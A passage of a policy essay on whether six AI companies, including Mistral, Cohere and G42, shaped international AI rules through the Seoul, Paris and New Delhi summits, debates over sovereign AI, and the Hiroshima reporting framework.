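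The text was still changing around the time of its release. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent priorities. The Dutch version, dated a day later, adds "verification". It also lists nine governments instead of six, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits Sakana AI from the companies. A government that joined late may have asked for the extra word. Verification means checking whether developers do as they promise, which neither Mistral nor Cohere has prominently demanded.

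### Sovereign AI

Sovereign AI has spread further than any other idea associated with the six companies, though it has changed in the process. In his New Delhi keynote, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that every government and hospital using AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". He considered a foreign supplier that could withdraw its service an unacceptable risk.

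Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also spoke in favour of sovereign AI at the summit. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that, unlike Mensch, he wanted countries to build their own systems on top of American technology. He rejected centralised international oversight and called complete self-sufficiency unrealistic. A country that followed his advice could call its AI sovereign and still depend on the suppliers Mensch had warned about.

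The governments' declaration did not settle this disagreement. It called for wider access to AI but, as Nolan notes, did not address the fact that a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and expertise. That omission probably helped get both the United States and China to sign, but it also left out Mensch's main complaint.

G42 gained more from New Delhi as a supplier than it could have gained from a clause in international rules. G42, Cerebras, an Abu Dhabi university and an Indian state research centre announced a supercomputer in India for universities, start-ups and government bodies. The Asia Group describes the machine as sovereign, although it will run on Cerebras's American-designed chips, so G42's business is closer to Kratsios's version of sovereignty than to Mensch's.

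The clearest record of consultation comes from the G7 meeting. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, said he told the gathering that the democracies should aim to produce the world's second most capable AI as well as the best. He was referring to China's place behind the United States. Cohere would be an obvious candidate for help if the leaders took his advice. By his account, they discussed "a number of proposals" on regulation and agreed that "we need something", but he did not leave with a text.

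### Which dangers the rules are about

Gomez and Mensch had both argued for less attention to catastrophic risks, so the topics of later summits are a fair test of their influence. For nearly two years, the summits focused less and less on those risks. *From Safety to Impact* (Bhatt, 2026) traces the change from existential risk at Bletchley to adoption and economic development in New Delhi.

*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, notes that the programme for the 2025 Paris summit left out any follow-up from the companies that had promised at Seoul to produce frameworks by then. That spared Mistral, TII and Samsung some embarrassment, but it also denied G42, Naver and Cohere an occasion to present their work to governments. A company that had done the work might have expected to gain some influence there.

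Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in New Delhi talked about loss of control and national security in the corridors, but that neither subject made it into the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, was more positive. He thought it was a good sign that companies had made any commitments, and he hoped binding agreements would follow.

Cohere and Mistral probably deserve little credit for this shift. The American government wanted less international oversight, and the French and Indian hosts wanted investment. Any of the three could have changed the agenda without help from two comparatively small companies.

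The signatories of the Paris Call, by contrast, then committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models, especially for risks from cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They named the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork. Cohere and Mistral both signed, although Cohere had declined to set thresholds for several of those dangers in its own framework, and Mistral's Mensch had called many warnings about extreme risk a distraction.

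Both companies therefore accepted a text that went against their position on the question they had argued about most openly. They may have changed their minds after a year of serious AI incidents, or they may have thought the promise would require little of them. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the declaration for lacking enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

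The Paris Call also sets no shared risk limits, and shaping those limits was the second route to influence that the Seoul text had offered. Governments had agreed at Seoul to work on common thresholds, but two and a half years later, at Paris, they were still promising to develop the methods. Canada or the UAE could hardly have won favourable limits for its companies when governments had not agreed on any.

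### Who writes the rules that count

Signing in Seoul did little to reduce the Americans' head start in shaping international rules. The commitments drew on American developers' policies, and G42 had help with its framework from METR and the French group SaferAI. Established developers and evaluators influenced the newer signatories more than the reverse.

Governments also gave the companies' promises limited recognition. In the Seoul Declaration, they "welcome" the updated OECD principles on AI and their own statement on safety science, but only "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UAE did not sign the declaration, so G42 and TII had no home government representing them in it.

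The Hiroshima process offered a more practical chance to influence international rules, because someone had to decide what companies should report. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that a task force of organisations informed the design. Its members could have influenced the questions that their competitors must answer, but there is no evidence that any of the six companies had a place on it. The system opened on 7 February 2025, and 19 companies had responded by April, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework*. The OECD counted 25 reports in the first round.

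Cohere may have a reason to use that system. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress on the New Delhi commitments through channels such as the Hiroshima framework, and the companies promised findings on AI use by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. If Cohere published good data on how businesses use its models, officials might rely on it when making policy. That influence would be modest, but more useful than signing another set of commitments.

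Binding laws matter more to these companies than any of the summit texts, and those laws did not require anyone to sign at Seoul. The EU, South Korea and California have all passed AI laws, and Naver rewrote its framework to fit the Korean law. Mistral's best-documented success came before Seoul, when three governments adopted much of its position on the EU's AI Act.

Even that success is hard to trace to Mistral alone, because regulating products instead of models was a common idea. Andrew Ng, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, urged much the same thing at the Seoul forum, minutes after the companies announced their business pledge.

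Mistral AI still puts considerable effort into influencing European law. In a policy paper on how Europe should develop AI "on Europe's terms", it complains that overlapping regulations create "legal quagmires" and calls for changes that would help European companies grow. This effort is sensible because the European Commission can enforce the AI Act against Mistral, while nobody can compel it to honour the Paris Call. Mistral can also argue its case in Europe as a local company with the French government's support, whether or not it ever publishes the framework it promised at Seoul.
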